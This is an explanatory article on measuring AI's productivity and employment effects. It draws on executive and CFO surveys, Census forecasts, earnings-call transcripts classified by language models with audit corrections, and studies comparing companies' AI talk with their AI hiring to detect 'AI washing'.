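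These averages depend on how the researchers converted survey answers into numbers. Executives chose between five answers, from a large negative effect (more than 5%) to a large positive one. The researchers counted every large effect as 7.5% and every small one as 2.5%. The 12% of companies that expected a large productivity gain account for about 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4% average. If those companies expected gains of 15%, the average would be about 2.3%. The average also includes the 60% of companies that expect no effect on productivity.

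The employment forecast covers only existing companies, and Yotzov and colleagues note that new companies may create other jobs. They calculate that the forecast amounts to about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries by 2028. Based on answers from some of the UK executives who expected cuts, about two-thirds of those cuts would come from hiring fewer people.

The forecasts have also changed quickly. In the spring of 2025, UK executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years. Nine months later, they expected a cut of 1.4%. They may have learned something as their companies used AI more, but such a large change in nine months also partly reflects the mood of the time.

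The researchers also put the executives' questions to about 3,000 US workers, who expected AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5% and productivity by 0.9%. Adding the two gives output growth of about 1.4%, slightly more than the 1.1% that the US executives' answers imply. The two groups disagree mainly about whether companies will need more people to produce that output.

Executives and workers each know something the other group doesn't. Executives decide how many people to hire, and a plan to leave vacancies unfilled is hard for workers to see. Workers may also believe reassurances like the one from Calloway's head of personnel. But workers do the tasks that AI is supposed to speed up, and they expect less than half the productivity gain that US executives do. There is a reasonable case for trusting executives more on jobs and workers more on productivity, though nobody can test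 either forecast before 2028.

The answers about the past seem more reliable, and they match what other surveys have found. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the two times the Census Bureau asked companies how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% of the companies that answered reported a decrease and 2.8% an increase. Two years later the figures were 2.0% and 2.3%, although far more companies were using AI by then.

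Executives who report "no effect" may also have failed to notice one. Calloway's finance chief had to guess how many of her unfilled jobs were due to AI, and a manager with less time might well have written zero. In Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to payroll records, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* that small companies that adopted AI in 2023 had since hired noticeably fewer people than their earlier growth suggested.

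### Reported and implied productivity gains

The CFO Survey of chief financial officers, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, can be used to check executives' optimism. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, collected answers from 734 financial executives near the end of 2025. Some of the executives were on the survey's regular panel, and others came through a professional association, the Nasdaq stock exchange and Duke's alumni network, so the sample isn't purely random.

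The researchers measured productivity in two ways. They asked each CFO how much AI had changed output per worker, which gives the reported gain. They also asked how much AI had changed the company's revenue and its employment, and from these two answers they calculated the implied gain:

implied gain = Δln(*Y*/*L*) = Δln *Y* − Δln *L*

Here *Y* is revenue, *L* is the number of employees, and Δln is the change in the logarithm, which for small changes is close to the percentage change. Both changes include only what the CFO attributes to AI. If AI raised a company's revenue by 2% and cut its workforce by 1%, the implied gain is about 3%.

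The average implied gain for 2025 was 0.6%, and the reported gains were two to three times larger. The table shows the difference between the average answers of small companies and those of large companies, which have at least 500 employees.

| Change due to AI | Small, 2025 | Large, 2025 | Small, 2026 (expected) | Large, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% | +1.82% | +1.83% |
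| Employment | −0.01% | −0.01% | +0.08% | −0.70% |
| Implied gain | 0.55% | 1.05% | 1.74% | 2.53% |
| Reported gain | 1.67% | 2.10% | 2.97% | 3.06% |

If small companies in 2025 had the same number of workers and each produced 1.67% more, their total output rose by about 1.67%. But AI raised their revenue by only 0.54%. Either the other 1.1 percentage points went into something customers hadn't paid for yet or into lower prices, or the productivity gain was smaller than 1.67%.

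Baslandze and colleagues think most of the reported gains haven't turned into revenue yet. Companies spend their first year with a new technology experimenting, training people and rearranging work, and the revenue comes later. Economists saw the same delay with computers, which is why Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The researchers also point out that the gains reported for 2025 are close to the gains implied by CFOs' expectations for 2026. For small companies, the table shows 1.67% and 1.74%.

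That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2026 figures are forecasts and the same CFOs gave both answers on the same day. It shows only that they expect revenue to catch up, which they would also expect if they were merely optimistic.

The gap may have other explanations. A CFO may be thinking only of the tasks that AI has sped up, not of the whole company. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers. Output per worker would then rise while revenue stayed flat, so the reported gain would be real but revenue would never catch up with it.

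The survey's answer format may also widen the gap. CFOs chose between ranges, and anything below 1% counted as "little to no change" and scored zero, while the range from 1 to 5% scored 3%. If a CFO believes that AI added 0.7% to revenue and 1.2% to output per worker, those estimates differ by half a point, but the researchers record a gap of 3 points. They found similar results with other ways of converting ranges to numbers, although no conversion can recover the CFO's original estimates.

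The next round of answers could help show whether the revenue from AI was late or CFOs were too optimistic. If it was late, CFOs looking back on 2026 should attribute about 1.8% more revenue to AI, as they forecast. If they were too optimistic, revenue will have fallen short again and they will have moved the expected gain to 2027. Until then, 0.6% is the better estimate of what AI had added to revenue per worker by the end of 2025, and the reported gains are better treated as an upper bound. Even the 0.6% depends on CFOs knowing how much of their revenue came from AI.

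On jobs, the CFOs were closer to the executives in the four-country survey. Weighted to represent the whole economy, their answers imply that AI will cut employment by just under 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs, with a 95% confidence interval from 262,000 to 741,000. Large companies expect to cut jobs, while small ones expect to add a few. Half of the CFOs wrote that AI would not replace any roles.

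### Were past forecasts right?

In every BTOS round, the Census Bureau asks companies whether they are using AI and whether they expect to be using it in six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by the government economists Highfill and Samuels, compares the share of companies that expected to be using AI with the share that were using it six months later, with data from 2023 to 2026.

Companies' forecasts of AI use were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. An error of 2 points can be large relative to the share of companies using AI, which was only about 4–10% under the old question. In an example from the paper reported by the trade publication TechInformed, companies in the third quarter of 2023 expected that share to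 grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%.

Adoption then briefly exceeded expectations, and recently it has been close to them. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of companies expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Highfill and Samuels call this pattern a learning curve. The total can be accurate even if many individual forecasts are wrong, because a company that adopts AI unexpectedly offsets one that planned to and didn't.

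Executives may forecast their company's AI use accurately without being able to forecast its effect on productivity. Using AI is mostly the company's own decision, so a manager who plans to buy a subscription next spring can predict that use fairly well. The effect on productivity also depends on workers, customers and competitors.

Managers also find out whether their six-month forecasts of AI use were right, and they can adjust the next one. With their three-year productivity forecasts, they never find out how productive the company would have been without AI, so they can keep making the same error for years.

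To support the reliability of their panels, Yotzov and colleagues also show that executives' year-ahead forecasts of their company's sales and employment closely match what happened. But a finance chief can correctly predict that sales will grow by 4% while being wrong about how much of that growth comes from AI.

Highfill and Samuels tried a more direct test. They took the reasons that early adopters gave for using AI in a 2019 Census Bureau survey, such as automating tasks or expanding the range of products, and looked for matching changes in each industry's output and inputs in later years. They found some links, such as greater use of research and development in industries where adopters gave certain reasons, but often there was no clear connection. Industry data are coarse, so some companies may have achieved their goals without it showing in the data. The test also covers the AI of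 2019, which was mostly a different technology from today's chatbots and agents. The results give no reason to think that companies predict AI's benefits as well as they now predict its use.

### What executives cannot see

Executives know AI mainly through other people's reports. Those in the four-country survey used it for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% didn't use it at all.

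The largest gap in executive surveys is probably AI use that workers don't tell anyone about. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of companies, while only 18% of companies used it in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures are 41% and 32%. In some of these companies, workers used AI even though the company had not formally adopted it. Companies reported these figures to the Census Bureau, so the figures exclude any use the respondents didn't know about.

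Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which a lot of workplace AI use happened without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. He doubts that this still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report such high rates themselves. His argument is good for the Atlanta Fed's survey, where the executives' figure is far above the workers', but weaker for the BTOS, whose employment-weighted figure is below the workers'.

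Workers have reasons to hide their use of AI. The company may forbid the tool, colleagues may think them lazy, and a manager who learns that a report takes one hour instead of three may ask for three reports. A worker who hides the tool can also keep the time it saves. If one of the 60 Calloway employees with a chatbot on his phone finishes his letters by lunch and pretends to work all afternoon, Calloway's output per worker doesn't change. An executive who reports no productivity gain is right about the company, although the technology saved half a day's work. Hidden use can therefore cause surveys to understate adoption even when their answers about productivity are correct. Productivity could also jump later without new technology if companies found a way to share the saved time with their workers.

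Asking workers directly doesn't solve the problem, since someone who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it from an interviewer. Researchers who study tax evasion and drug use have long used list experiments to get around this. They divide workers at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus "I use AI at work without telling my manager". Nobody reveals which statements apply to them, but the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who hide their AI use. If the averages were 2.00 and 2.06, the estimate would be 6%, the same as Calloway's 60 out of 1,000.

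This privacy makes the estimate noisier. If people's counts typically vary by about 1, the random error on the difference between two groups of *n* workers is about √(2/*n*). Splitting everyone at Calloway into two groups of 500 would give an error of 6 points on a share of 6%. An error of 1 point would require about 20,000 workers in each group. Most worker surveys reach far fewer people, so a list experiment could show whether hiding is common across the economy but not whether it is common at one company.

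Ordinary worker surveys have limits too. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes use as "widespread but shallow" and finds that fewer than half of workers in most occupations use generative AI. Allen reports that 12% of workers used it daily and 41% used it at all. Estimates also vary between worker surveys. Another survey, cited in The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, put the share using it at 36% at the end of 2025.

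What workers report about AI use may be more closely related to output than what companies report. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels compared the same industries across states in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* and found that output since 2020 had grown more where more workers said they used AI. They didn't find this pattern with companies' answers to the BTOS, perhaps partly because they had those figures only by industry, which left fewer comparisons. Their results also don't show that AI caused the growth, since fast-growing companies may have more money and more reason to try new tools.

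## Earnings calls and company filings

Executives of listed companies also talk about AI in public to potential investors. On an earnings call, the chief executive and finance chief usually read from a script before taking analysts' questions, and anyone can listen. Goldman Sachs (2026), for example, published a phone number and a web link for its call on July 14, 2026, and promised a replay. The main filings with the SEC are the annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (10-Q) and notices of important events (8-K). The 8-Ks include the press releases that announce results.

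Earnings calls and company filings cover the same companies for many years and, unlike surveys, don't depend on companies answering a questionnaire. But they leave out nearly all small businesses, and companies have an incentive to say things that appeal to investors.

### How a transcript becomes a number

There are too many earnings call transcripts to read by hand, so researchers use software to find and label the relevant sentences. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used 340,361 calls from more than 15,000 companies worldwide to record which companies use AI and when they started.

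They began with a keyword search. Their list includes "artificial intelligence", the names of chatbots, and quantum computing, which isn't AI. A long list like this produces many false matches, such as a greeting to listeners of a call by SES AI, a company with "AI" in its name, but a short list misses more discussion of AI. No list would find Calloway's scheduling software if the company's executives never mentioned that the software contains AI. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, a study of US company filings, Karasan (2026) tested a keyword search by planting sentences in the text and checking whether the search found them. The test showed that the search could find the terms on its list, but it didn't measure how much discussion of AI uses other words.

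Researchers then usually keep the sentences immediately before and after each keyword hit, because the result may not be in the sentence that contains the keyword. Suppose Calloway's chief executive says, "We gave our claims handlers an AI assistant in January. It has halved the time they spend on letters." The keyword is in the first sentence and the result is in the second. If the chief executive adds a sentence between them to thank the staff, the result is left out.

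Next, a language model reads each extract and labels it. Rice and Guerrini instructed theirs to answer yes if the company was using, testing or investing in AI, and no for general remarks or plans more than three months away. The model also had to identify the speaker, because managers call the company "we" and analysts call it "you". The count depends heavily on the definition of adoption. Rice and Guerrini counted an Indian insurer's trial of a customer-service chatbot as AI adoption, but Karasan's rules would label it a pilot and exclude it from current use.

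People then check a sample of the labels. Rice and Guerrini labeled 500 sentences by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs on 87.2%. Agreement was almost complete where the model's confidence was very high, but only 71% for "yes" labels with a confidence of 70 to 79 out of 100.

Overall accuracy can make a model look better than it is. Karasan's model labeled about 91% of passages correctly but missed 43% of the statements that a company was currently using AI. Only about 17% of passages were such statements, so a model that never identified one would still have been right about 83% of the time.

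Finally, researchers add up the labels by sentence, call or company. Rice and Guerrini count a company as an adopter once it has had two AI-positive quarters in a row, so a single answer to an analyst's question isn't enough. They then count it as an adopter permanently, even if it abandons its AI tools the following year. They never count companies that use AI without mentioning it.

### What executives say about AI and productivity

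Economists at the St. Louis Fed applied a similar method to about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 listed US companies, covering 2000 to 2025. They searched for words such as "productive" and "efficiency", which also caught remarks about productive meetings. A small language model then discarded the irrelevant sentences and labeled the other 910,955 by whether they mentioned AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the change was in the past, present or future.

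Almost none of the productivity sentences mentioned AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but roughly 15% did by the end of 2025. About 95% of these AI sentences were about future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of the other productivity sentences. The AI sentences were also more likely to describe productivity as increasing (95%, against 75% of the others).

If the same proportions held at the end of 2025, AI gains that had already happened or were under way made up less than 1% of what executives said about productivity (5% of 15%), while other past or current gains and losses made up about 21%. AI therefore accounted for only about one in thirty sentences about past or current changes in productivity.

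The 5% figure is sensitive to labeling errors, and the economists describe no human check of the model's labels. If the model mislabeled one in twenty sentences about the future as being about the present, that error alone could produce the whole 5%. The finding that most of the talk is about the future would hold even with much larger errors.

A company can describe future gains from AI while already using it, as in "We are using AI to speed up claims next year." The St. Louis Fed economists found that the phrase "generative AI" became less common in 2025 while "using AI" and "AI tools" became more common, though the share of sentences about the future stayed about the same.

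The positive tone depends partly on which sentences the researchers chose. An earlier study of calls, *AI Optimism and Uncertainty* (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025), looked at all sentences that mentioned AI, not just those about productivity. A little over 30% were optimistic, 10% were pessimistic and the rest were neutral. People who bring up AI while discussing efficiency usually promise that AI will improve it, whereas worries about competitors or regulation come up elsewhere in the call.

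### Why the law favors the future tense

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, covers false statements on earnings calls as well as in filings, as long as the speaker knew that an important claim was false or was reckless about it. Filings carry more legal risk. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime. Large companies also usually make these reports part of the documents they use to sell new shares or bonds, so buyers can sue the company over a false statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Nobody certifies call transcripts, and they don't normally become part of those documents.

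The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects predictions that companies make on earnings calls and in filings, under a provision known as the safe harbor for forward-looking statements. Investors who sue over a prediction lose if the company labeled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. On a call, the speaker can refer listeners to written warnings, so calls often open with someone reading a disclaimer. The safe harbor doesn't cover a company's financial statements, and it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case.

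Suppose AI has raised Calloway's output per worker by 3%, but its chief executive wants to mention a 10% gain. If he says "AI has raised our output per worker by 10%", the claim is false and shareholders could sue. He could fairly safely say "We expect AI to raise our output per worker by 10%" if he includes the right warnings and doesn't know it won't happen. He could also safely say "AI is transforming the way we work", because courts treat such vague praise as something no sensible investor relies on. Forecasters need the first kind of statement, a precise claim about the present, but it is the riskiest of the three for the company.

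The legal safe harbor can't be the main reason AI sentences are more often about the future, because it also protects predictions about new warehouses. Only three-quarters of the other productivity sentences were about the future, 20 points less than for AI, so the difference must come from something specific to AI. The simplest explanation is that most of AI's gains haven't happened yet, as the finance chiefs' low revenue figures also suggest, though executives may also be more optimistic about AI than about warehouses.

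The safe harbor probably also leads companies to write more about AI in their filings. The written warnings that protect a prediction usually appear in the annual report's list of risks, so the more executives predict about AI on their calls, the more reason their lawyers have to add warnings about AI to that list, even if the company's use of AI hasn't changed.

### Dilution and displacement in filings

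Karasan's study shows how much of the AI text in filings is about something other than use. It covers 33,064 filings from 2017 to 2025 by companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point in those years. A passage counts as describing current use only if it says that the company itself is using an identified AI technology for a stated purpose, or has finished installing it.

| Passages per 100 filings | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Growth |
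|---|---|---|---|
| All passages about AI | 29.3 | 185.4 | 6.3-fold |
| Describing current use | 7.6 | 24.9 | 3.3-fold |
| Everything else | 21.8 | 160.4 | 7.4-fold |
| Share describing current use | 25.76% | 13.45% | |

Counting mentions of AI would make the growth in reported use look about twice as large as it was, and looking only at the share would wrongly suggest that companies had less to report than before.

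Karasan calls this pattern dilution. Suppose Calloway's annual report had four passages about AI in 2022, one of them about current use. If the 2025 report has 24 passages and three describe current use, the share has fallen from a quarter to an eighth even though Calloway reports more use than before. If none of the 24 describes current use, other talk about AI has replaced the reports of use, which Karasan calls displacement. Displacement would be more worrying, because it would suggest that companies were talking about AI instead of using it.

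Within the same sector and type of filing, the share fell by 13.4 points, so the fall isn't due to a change in the mix of industries or filings. But Karasan didn't follow individual companies over time, so part of the fall could come from companies that began to mention AI only recently. Most of the fall happened by 2023, when AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings while statements of current use stayed at about 9. Those statements then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Total mentions grew roughly in step with them, so the share has stayed between 12% and 14% since 2023.

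The extra text was mostly general or unclear. The share of passages in that category rose from 66% in the earlier period to 81% in the later one, while the share describing planned use barely changed, from 7% to 6%. This seems to conflict with the calls, where nearly everything was about the future, but the studies measured different things. The St. Louis Fed economists recorded when a productivity gain would arrive, and Karasan recorded whether the AI was already running. Karasan also counts the risk warnings in filings as general text without separating them out, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from these warnings.

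Companies also repeat themselves, so several passages may describe the same chatbot. By the model's uncorrected labels, the number of companies a year with at least one statement of current use rose from about 66 to about 124, which is less than double, while the number of passages rose 3.3-fold.

### Correcting the model with an audit

Karasan's model labeled 11.6% of all the passages as current use, and the corrected figure is 16.5%. The correction uses 1,000 passages that a person also labeled:

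*p* = (1/*N*) × [Σ *Ŷ* + Σ (*Y* − *Ŷ*)/*π*]

Here *N* is the number of passages, *Ŷ* is the model's label (1 for current use, 0 for anything else), *Y* is the person's label, and *π* is the chance that the passage had of entering the audit. The first sum covers every passage and the second only the audited ones. Dividing by *π* makes each audited passage stand in for similar ones that nobody read. (For 200 passages from an early test, Karasan sets *π* to 1, so they stand only for themselves.)

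Suppose the model labels 100 of 1,000 passages as current use. The auditor reads 50 of those 100 and finds 10 wrong labels. Each had a one-in-two chance of being read, so each counts as two errors, and the total falls by 20. She also reads 90 of the other 900 and finds 9 that the model missed. Each had a one-in-ten chance of being read, so each counts as ten, and the total rises by 90. The corrected count is 100 − 20 + 90 = 170, or 17% of the passages.

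The auditor's labels alone give the same answer. She confirmed 40 passages that each represent two and found 9 that each represent ten, for a total of 80 + 90 = 170. The model's mistakes cancel out of the overall estimate. The model sorts the passages so that the auditor can devote more of her time to the rare ones likely to describe current use.

In the real data, the model labeled 3,049 of 26,279 passages as current use. The audit removed about 590 of these and added about 1,886, for a total of 4,345. Karasan had decided in advance to use the model's labels uncorrected only if at least 85% of its positive labels were right, but only 81% were.

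The 95% confidence interval is 14% to 19%, which accounts for sampling error in the audit but not for mistakes by the auditor. The largest group consists of the passages that the model was most confident did not describe current use. Each audited passage in that group represents about 65 others on average, so one wrong label changes the overall share by about a quarter of a percentage point. When Karasan used an alternative set of labels for 300 passages, the share was 15.7%. The share describing current use fell by about half between the two periods under both the model's labels and the corrected ones.

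### Keyword errors that change over time

*What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026), a working paper from Southern Methodist University (SMU), shows that the errors in a crude keyword count change. If they stayed the same, as with the undercount in the Census Bureau's survey, a forecaster could still use the count. The paper sorts documents from 6,934 listed US companies into three groups: those with a substantiated claim about the company's own AI, those with a weak claim, and those with no valid claim.

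The paper reports precision, the proportion of items a method picks out that belong. Keyword search had a precision of 0.493, so about half of what it found was not a substantiated claim about the company's own AI. The full classification reached 0.940. Across companies and years, the keyword measure exceeded the stricter one by a median of 21.3 percentage points.

In the early years, most of the false hits were unrelated acronyms and other coincidental matches (a pesticide maker might write "AI" for "active ingredient"). Later, most were discussions of other organizations' AI. Subtracting a fixed 21 points from every year's count would therefore not correct the trend. Researchers need to audit each period separately, as Karasan did by sampling the 800 passages from both periods.

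Weak claims are a poor predictor of substantiated ones. Of the companies that made a substantiated claim, 77% had never made a weak one before, so a forecaster who waits for companies to move from weak claims to substantiated ones will miss most of them.

The stricter labels, which identified companies' claims about their own AI, were also related to later AI patents, while keyword counts had no detectable relationship with them. However, the stricter labels predicted patents no better than keyword counts for companies outside the group used to build the model.

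### Companies that put a number on it

Investment analysts look for statements that are harder to fake, such as a figure for what AI has achieved. The share of companies that qualify falls quickly as the test gets stricter. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*, found that the term "AI" came up on 337 of 498 calls about the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits* reports a count by Morgan Stanley, and Investing.com's *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026) reports one by Goldman Sachs. Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* covers earlier counts by both banks.

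| What the company did on its call | Quarter of results | Share of S&P 500 | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "AI" at least once | Q1 2026 | 68% | FactSet |
| Discussed AI in connection with productivity | Q4 2025 | About half | Goldman Sachs |
| Cited a measurable benefit from AI | Q2 2026 | 25% | Morgan Stanley |
| Gave a figure for AI's effect on a specific use | Q2 2026 | 11% | Goldman Sachs |
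| Gave a figure for AI's effect on earnings | Q2 2026 | 2% | Goldman Sachs |

The 2% is about ten companies. The gap between the banks' counts of 25% and 11%, which sound like measures of the same thing, shows how much the result depends on the analyst's definition. Axios calls such counts subjective.

Morgan Stanley's figure has nearly doubled in a year, from 14% in the second quarter of 2025, but it has hardly changed in 2026. Goldman's figure for specific uses was 10% for the last quarter of 2025 and is 11% now. The Corner's *25 per cent of S&P companies already reporting measurable benefits from AI* shows the same slowdown among the companies Morgan Stanley considers AI adopters, where the share rose from 21% to 37% in three quarters and then to 40%.

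A precise figure may still be a poor measure of a company's output per worker. Axios quotes the toymaker Hasbro as saying that AI-assisted design cut the time from concept to physical prototype by about 80%. That is the time the project takes, not the hours of work involved, and designing prototypes is a small part of selling toys. Similarly, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman's analysis of the calls about late 2025 found a gain of about 30% in two specific uses but no meaningful link across the whole economy. The Next Web suggests trusting a claim more if it gives a figure, a function and a baseline, because outsiders could then check it.

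Goldman found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in second-quarter earnings growth between companies that quantified their AI gains and the rest of the S&P 500. Galani, Rotaru and Dumitru (2026), in *AI Disclosure Dynamics in Large Global Corporations*, studied the public reports of 300 of the world's largest companies from 2020 to 2024 and found no material association between how often a company mentioned AI and short-term changes in its revenue, profit or employment.

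Rice and Guerrini did find a difference, using their stricter test of two AI-positive quarters in a row. They matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that never met the test. Since ChatGPT's release, employment has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at the adopters than at the matched companies. Revenue per employee has grown about 1.6 points a year faster, though that result is only marginally significant.

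Some of the comparison companies probably use AI without talking about it, which would make the measured difference too small. The difference could also be too large, because a company already planning job cuts may start talking about AI to make the plan sound better, and the comparison would then attribute those cuts to AI.

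## Checking companies' AI claims against their AI hiring and investment

Careful labeling of a transcript can show what a company claims about its AI, but not whether the claim is true. Several researchers have therefore compared companies' claims with evidence that isn't produced for investors, such as how many AI specialists the companies employ.

### How the comparison works

Researchers give each company one score for what it says about AI and another for what it does. The first score comes from earnings calls or annual reports, usually through a keyword search and a language model. The second usually comes from job histories that people post on sites such as LinkedIn. Data firms collect these histories, and researchers search the job descriptions for AI terms. If 1,000 people list a job at a company and 20 of them mention machine learning in the description, the company scores 2%. Some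 researchers base the second score on patents or capital spending instead.

A researcher can then subtract one score from the other and treat a large gap as a sign of AI washing or AI hushing. Or she can test whether companies that talk more about AI later hire more specialists.

### Does talk predict hiring?

In *AI Washing* (2025), Boyuan Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, took the second approach. Li studied 721 listed US companies outside the information and technology industries from 2016 to mid-2024, all of which had mentioned AI on at least one call. Li counted AI terms relative to the length of executives' prepared remarks, giving more weight to terms closer in meaning to "AI" that year. Li used a language model to keep only remarks about AI work that was already under way inside the company and required employees with AI skills.

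Companies that talked more about AI tended to have more AI staff later. But when Li compared each company only with its own past, its talk over the previous eight quarters didn't predict its AI staff. Suppose a large bank mentions AI ten times on each call and has 5% AI staff, while a small retailer mentions it twice and has 1%. If both double their mentions and neither hires anyone, the bank still talks more about AI and has a larger share of AI staff, but neither company's increase in talk was followed by hiring. Li's explanation is that companies with certain lasting traits, such as size, age and research spending, both talk more about AI and hire more specialists.

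A forecaster can use how much companies talk about AI to guess which ones employ AI specialists, but can't conclude from an increase in a company's talk about AI since last year that it is hiring them.

Errors in the talk scores may partly explain the second result. Comparing a company with itself over time removes most of the real differences in talk but keeps the errors. Suppose real differences between companies have a variance of 9, real changes within a company a variance of 1, and measurement errors a variance of 3. Across companies, 10/13 of the variation in the scores is real, or 77%. Within a company only 1/4 is real, so the estimated link between talk and hiring would shrink to about a quarter of its true size. An estimate that small is easy to miss, even with 20,135 company-quarters of data.

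Before 2019, a company's talk about AI predicted its later AI staff, even when Li compared each company only with its own past. The link has been much weaker since then, and noise alone doesn't explain the change.

Li also checked both scores against patents. Companies with more AI staff later filed more AI patents, and more valuable ones, while talk had a small negative association with patents. The data include only patents issued by the end of 2023, and patents usually take about two years to issue, so this test covers hardly any of the AI work that companies began after ChatGPT appeared.

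### What companies gain by talking

If talk about AI doesn't lead to hiring, executives may have another reason for it, such as a higher share price. Li measured how much each company's shares beat the market in the three days around its earnings call. In Li's later version of *AI Washing*, a conference poster, companies whose AI talk score was one standard deviation higher gained an extra 0.2%, or $20 million for a company worth $10 billion, while AI staff made no difference.

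In the July 2025 draft, AI talk still went with somewhat higher returns a year after the call, but companies that added no AI staff over the next four quarters fell behind. The poster instead defines talk as plans for future AI development inside the company, and there the initial gain turned into a 1.9% loss within a year. Each additional standard deviation of AI staff went with a 9.3% gain over 12 months, though some of that may reflect investors' general enthusiasm for AI companies over those years.

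Executives' incentives also seem to affect how much they talk about AI. Li compared chief executives whose personal wealth depended most on the share price with those whose wealth depended least. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's companies increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than the others, with no significant difference in AI staff. The poster also has a sharper test, using earnings calls held less than a week before a company sold new shares. On those calls, executives talked much more about AI, AI staff didn't rise, and investors rewarded the talk about seven times as much as usual. A company might mention AI then because it wants the money for an AI project, but the timing fits opportunism better.

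Li also counted 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company talked about its AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. These cases came from at most about a third of the sample, mostly smaller manufacturers. Professional investors seem to notice, since funds that specialize in AI companies were more likely to hold companies with AI staff and to avoid those that only talked about AI.

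*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) found much the same among non-financial companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. Companies' talk about AI didn't predict their action, measured by combining patents on core algorithms, AI assets on the balance sheet and the pay of key technical staff. The gap between talk and action was wider among companies that had trouble raising money. Long-term investors such as social security funds, which often visit companies in person, sold shares in those with the largest gaps.

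The Chinese result is weaker evidence about ordinary talk than it seems. Wen and Guo multiplied each company's count of AI terms by an exaggeration score that a model assigned based on the company's investor slides. Their talk score is therefore high mainly for companies the model rated as exaggerating, which are unlikely to be the biggest investors.

### Ranking companies against their peers

Barrios and colleagues (2025) label a company an AI washer if it is in the top third for AI disclosure and the bottom third for AI-skilled employees. Ju, who describes their method, wanted to identify hushing as well. Ju ranks each company from 1 to 10 among its peers for what it says about AI investments it has already made, and again for its share of AI-skilled employees, then subtracts the second rank from the first. A company ranked 9 for disclosure and 3 for employees has a gap of +6, which indicates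 washing, while the reverse ranks give a gap of −6, which indicates hushing. Ju leaves out plans and general remarks about AI, so a company that only hopes to use it doesn't count as a washer.

This method can't detect exaggeration that every company shares, because the ranks would stay the same if they all doubled their AI talk. It will also find washers even if nobody exaggerates, as long as the measures are noisy. If the two ranks were unrelated, 45% of companies would have a positive gap and 45% a negative one, and the average gap would be 3.3 places. By the same logic, 11% of companies would meet the definition that Barrios and colleagues use. Ju found no significant relationship between how much companies disclose and their AI staff, and interprets this as evidence that companies rarely disclose in proportion to what they invest, but the same result would appear if AI staff were a poor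 measure of investment.

Ju therefore checked whether the gap predicts other signs of trouble. Shareholder lawsuits over AI washing were concentrated among companies with large positive gaps, although companies that say a lot about AI also make more statements that shareholders can sue over. Analysts' forecasts were less accurate for companies at both extremes. The best evidence that the gap measures something real is that an investor who bought the apparent hushers and bet against the apparent washers would have earned abnormal returns over the next one to two years.

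To test whether pressure from rivals increases washing, Ju measured pressure as rivals' accumulated research spending over five years, weighted toward closer competitors, divided by the company's own. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure widened the gap by 0.78 places, about 15% of the gap's standard deviation. Companies under more pressure also hired more AI staff, but their talk about AI increased more.

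A boom in an industry, for example, could raise both rivals' spending and a company's AI talk. To rule out such causes, Ju used US states' research tax credits. A credit in one state leads rivals there to spend more on research without directly affecting a company based elsewhere. The gap still widened when rivals' spending rose this way. That is good evidence that rivals' spending causes the gap, but not that the gap is dishonest. A company that has fallen behind in research may buy AI from a supplier because it can't build its own in time, and would then have more to say about AI without having more specialists. However, the effect was stronger among companies that use a lot of boilerplate in their reports, which is easier to explain by exaggeration.

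### Evidence that talk means something

Other researchers have found that companies' talk about AI is associated with real changes, especially in spending. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) classifies a listed company as AI-positive if the sentences about AI on its call contain many more positive words than negative ones. Nearly a quarter of companies met this test by the third quarter of 2025. In the first three quarters of that year, AI-positive companies' capital spending grew about 25 percentage points faster than that of other companies. They have accounted for all the growth in listed companies' capital spending since the start of 2024.

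The largest 1% of companies supplied 10 of the 11 points by which AI-positive companies raised capital spending in 2025. Most of the increase came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which were building data centers. Many of the other companies barely increased their spending. The result also doesn't establish that companies talk about AI before they spend on it, since executives have to explain large recent spending to analysts, such as the $24 billion Alphabet spent in one quarter.

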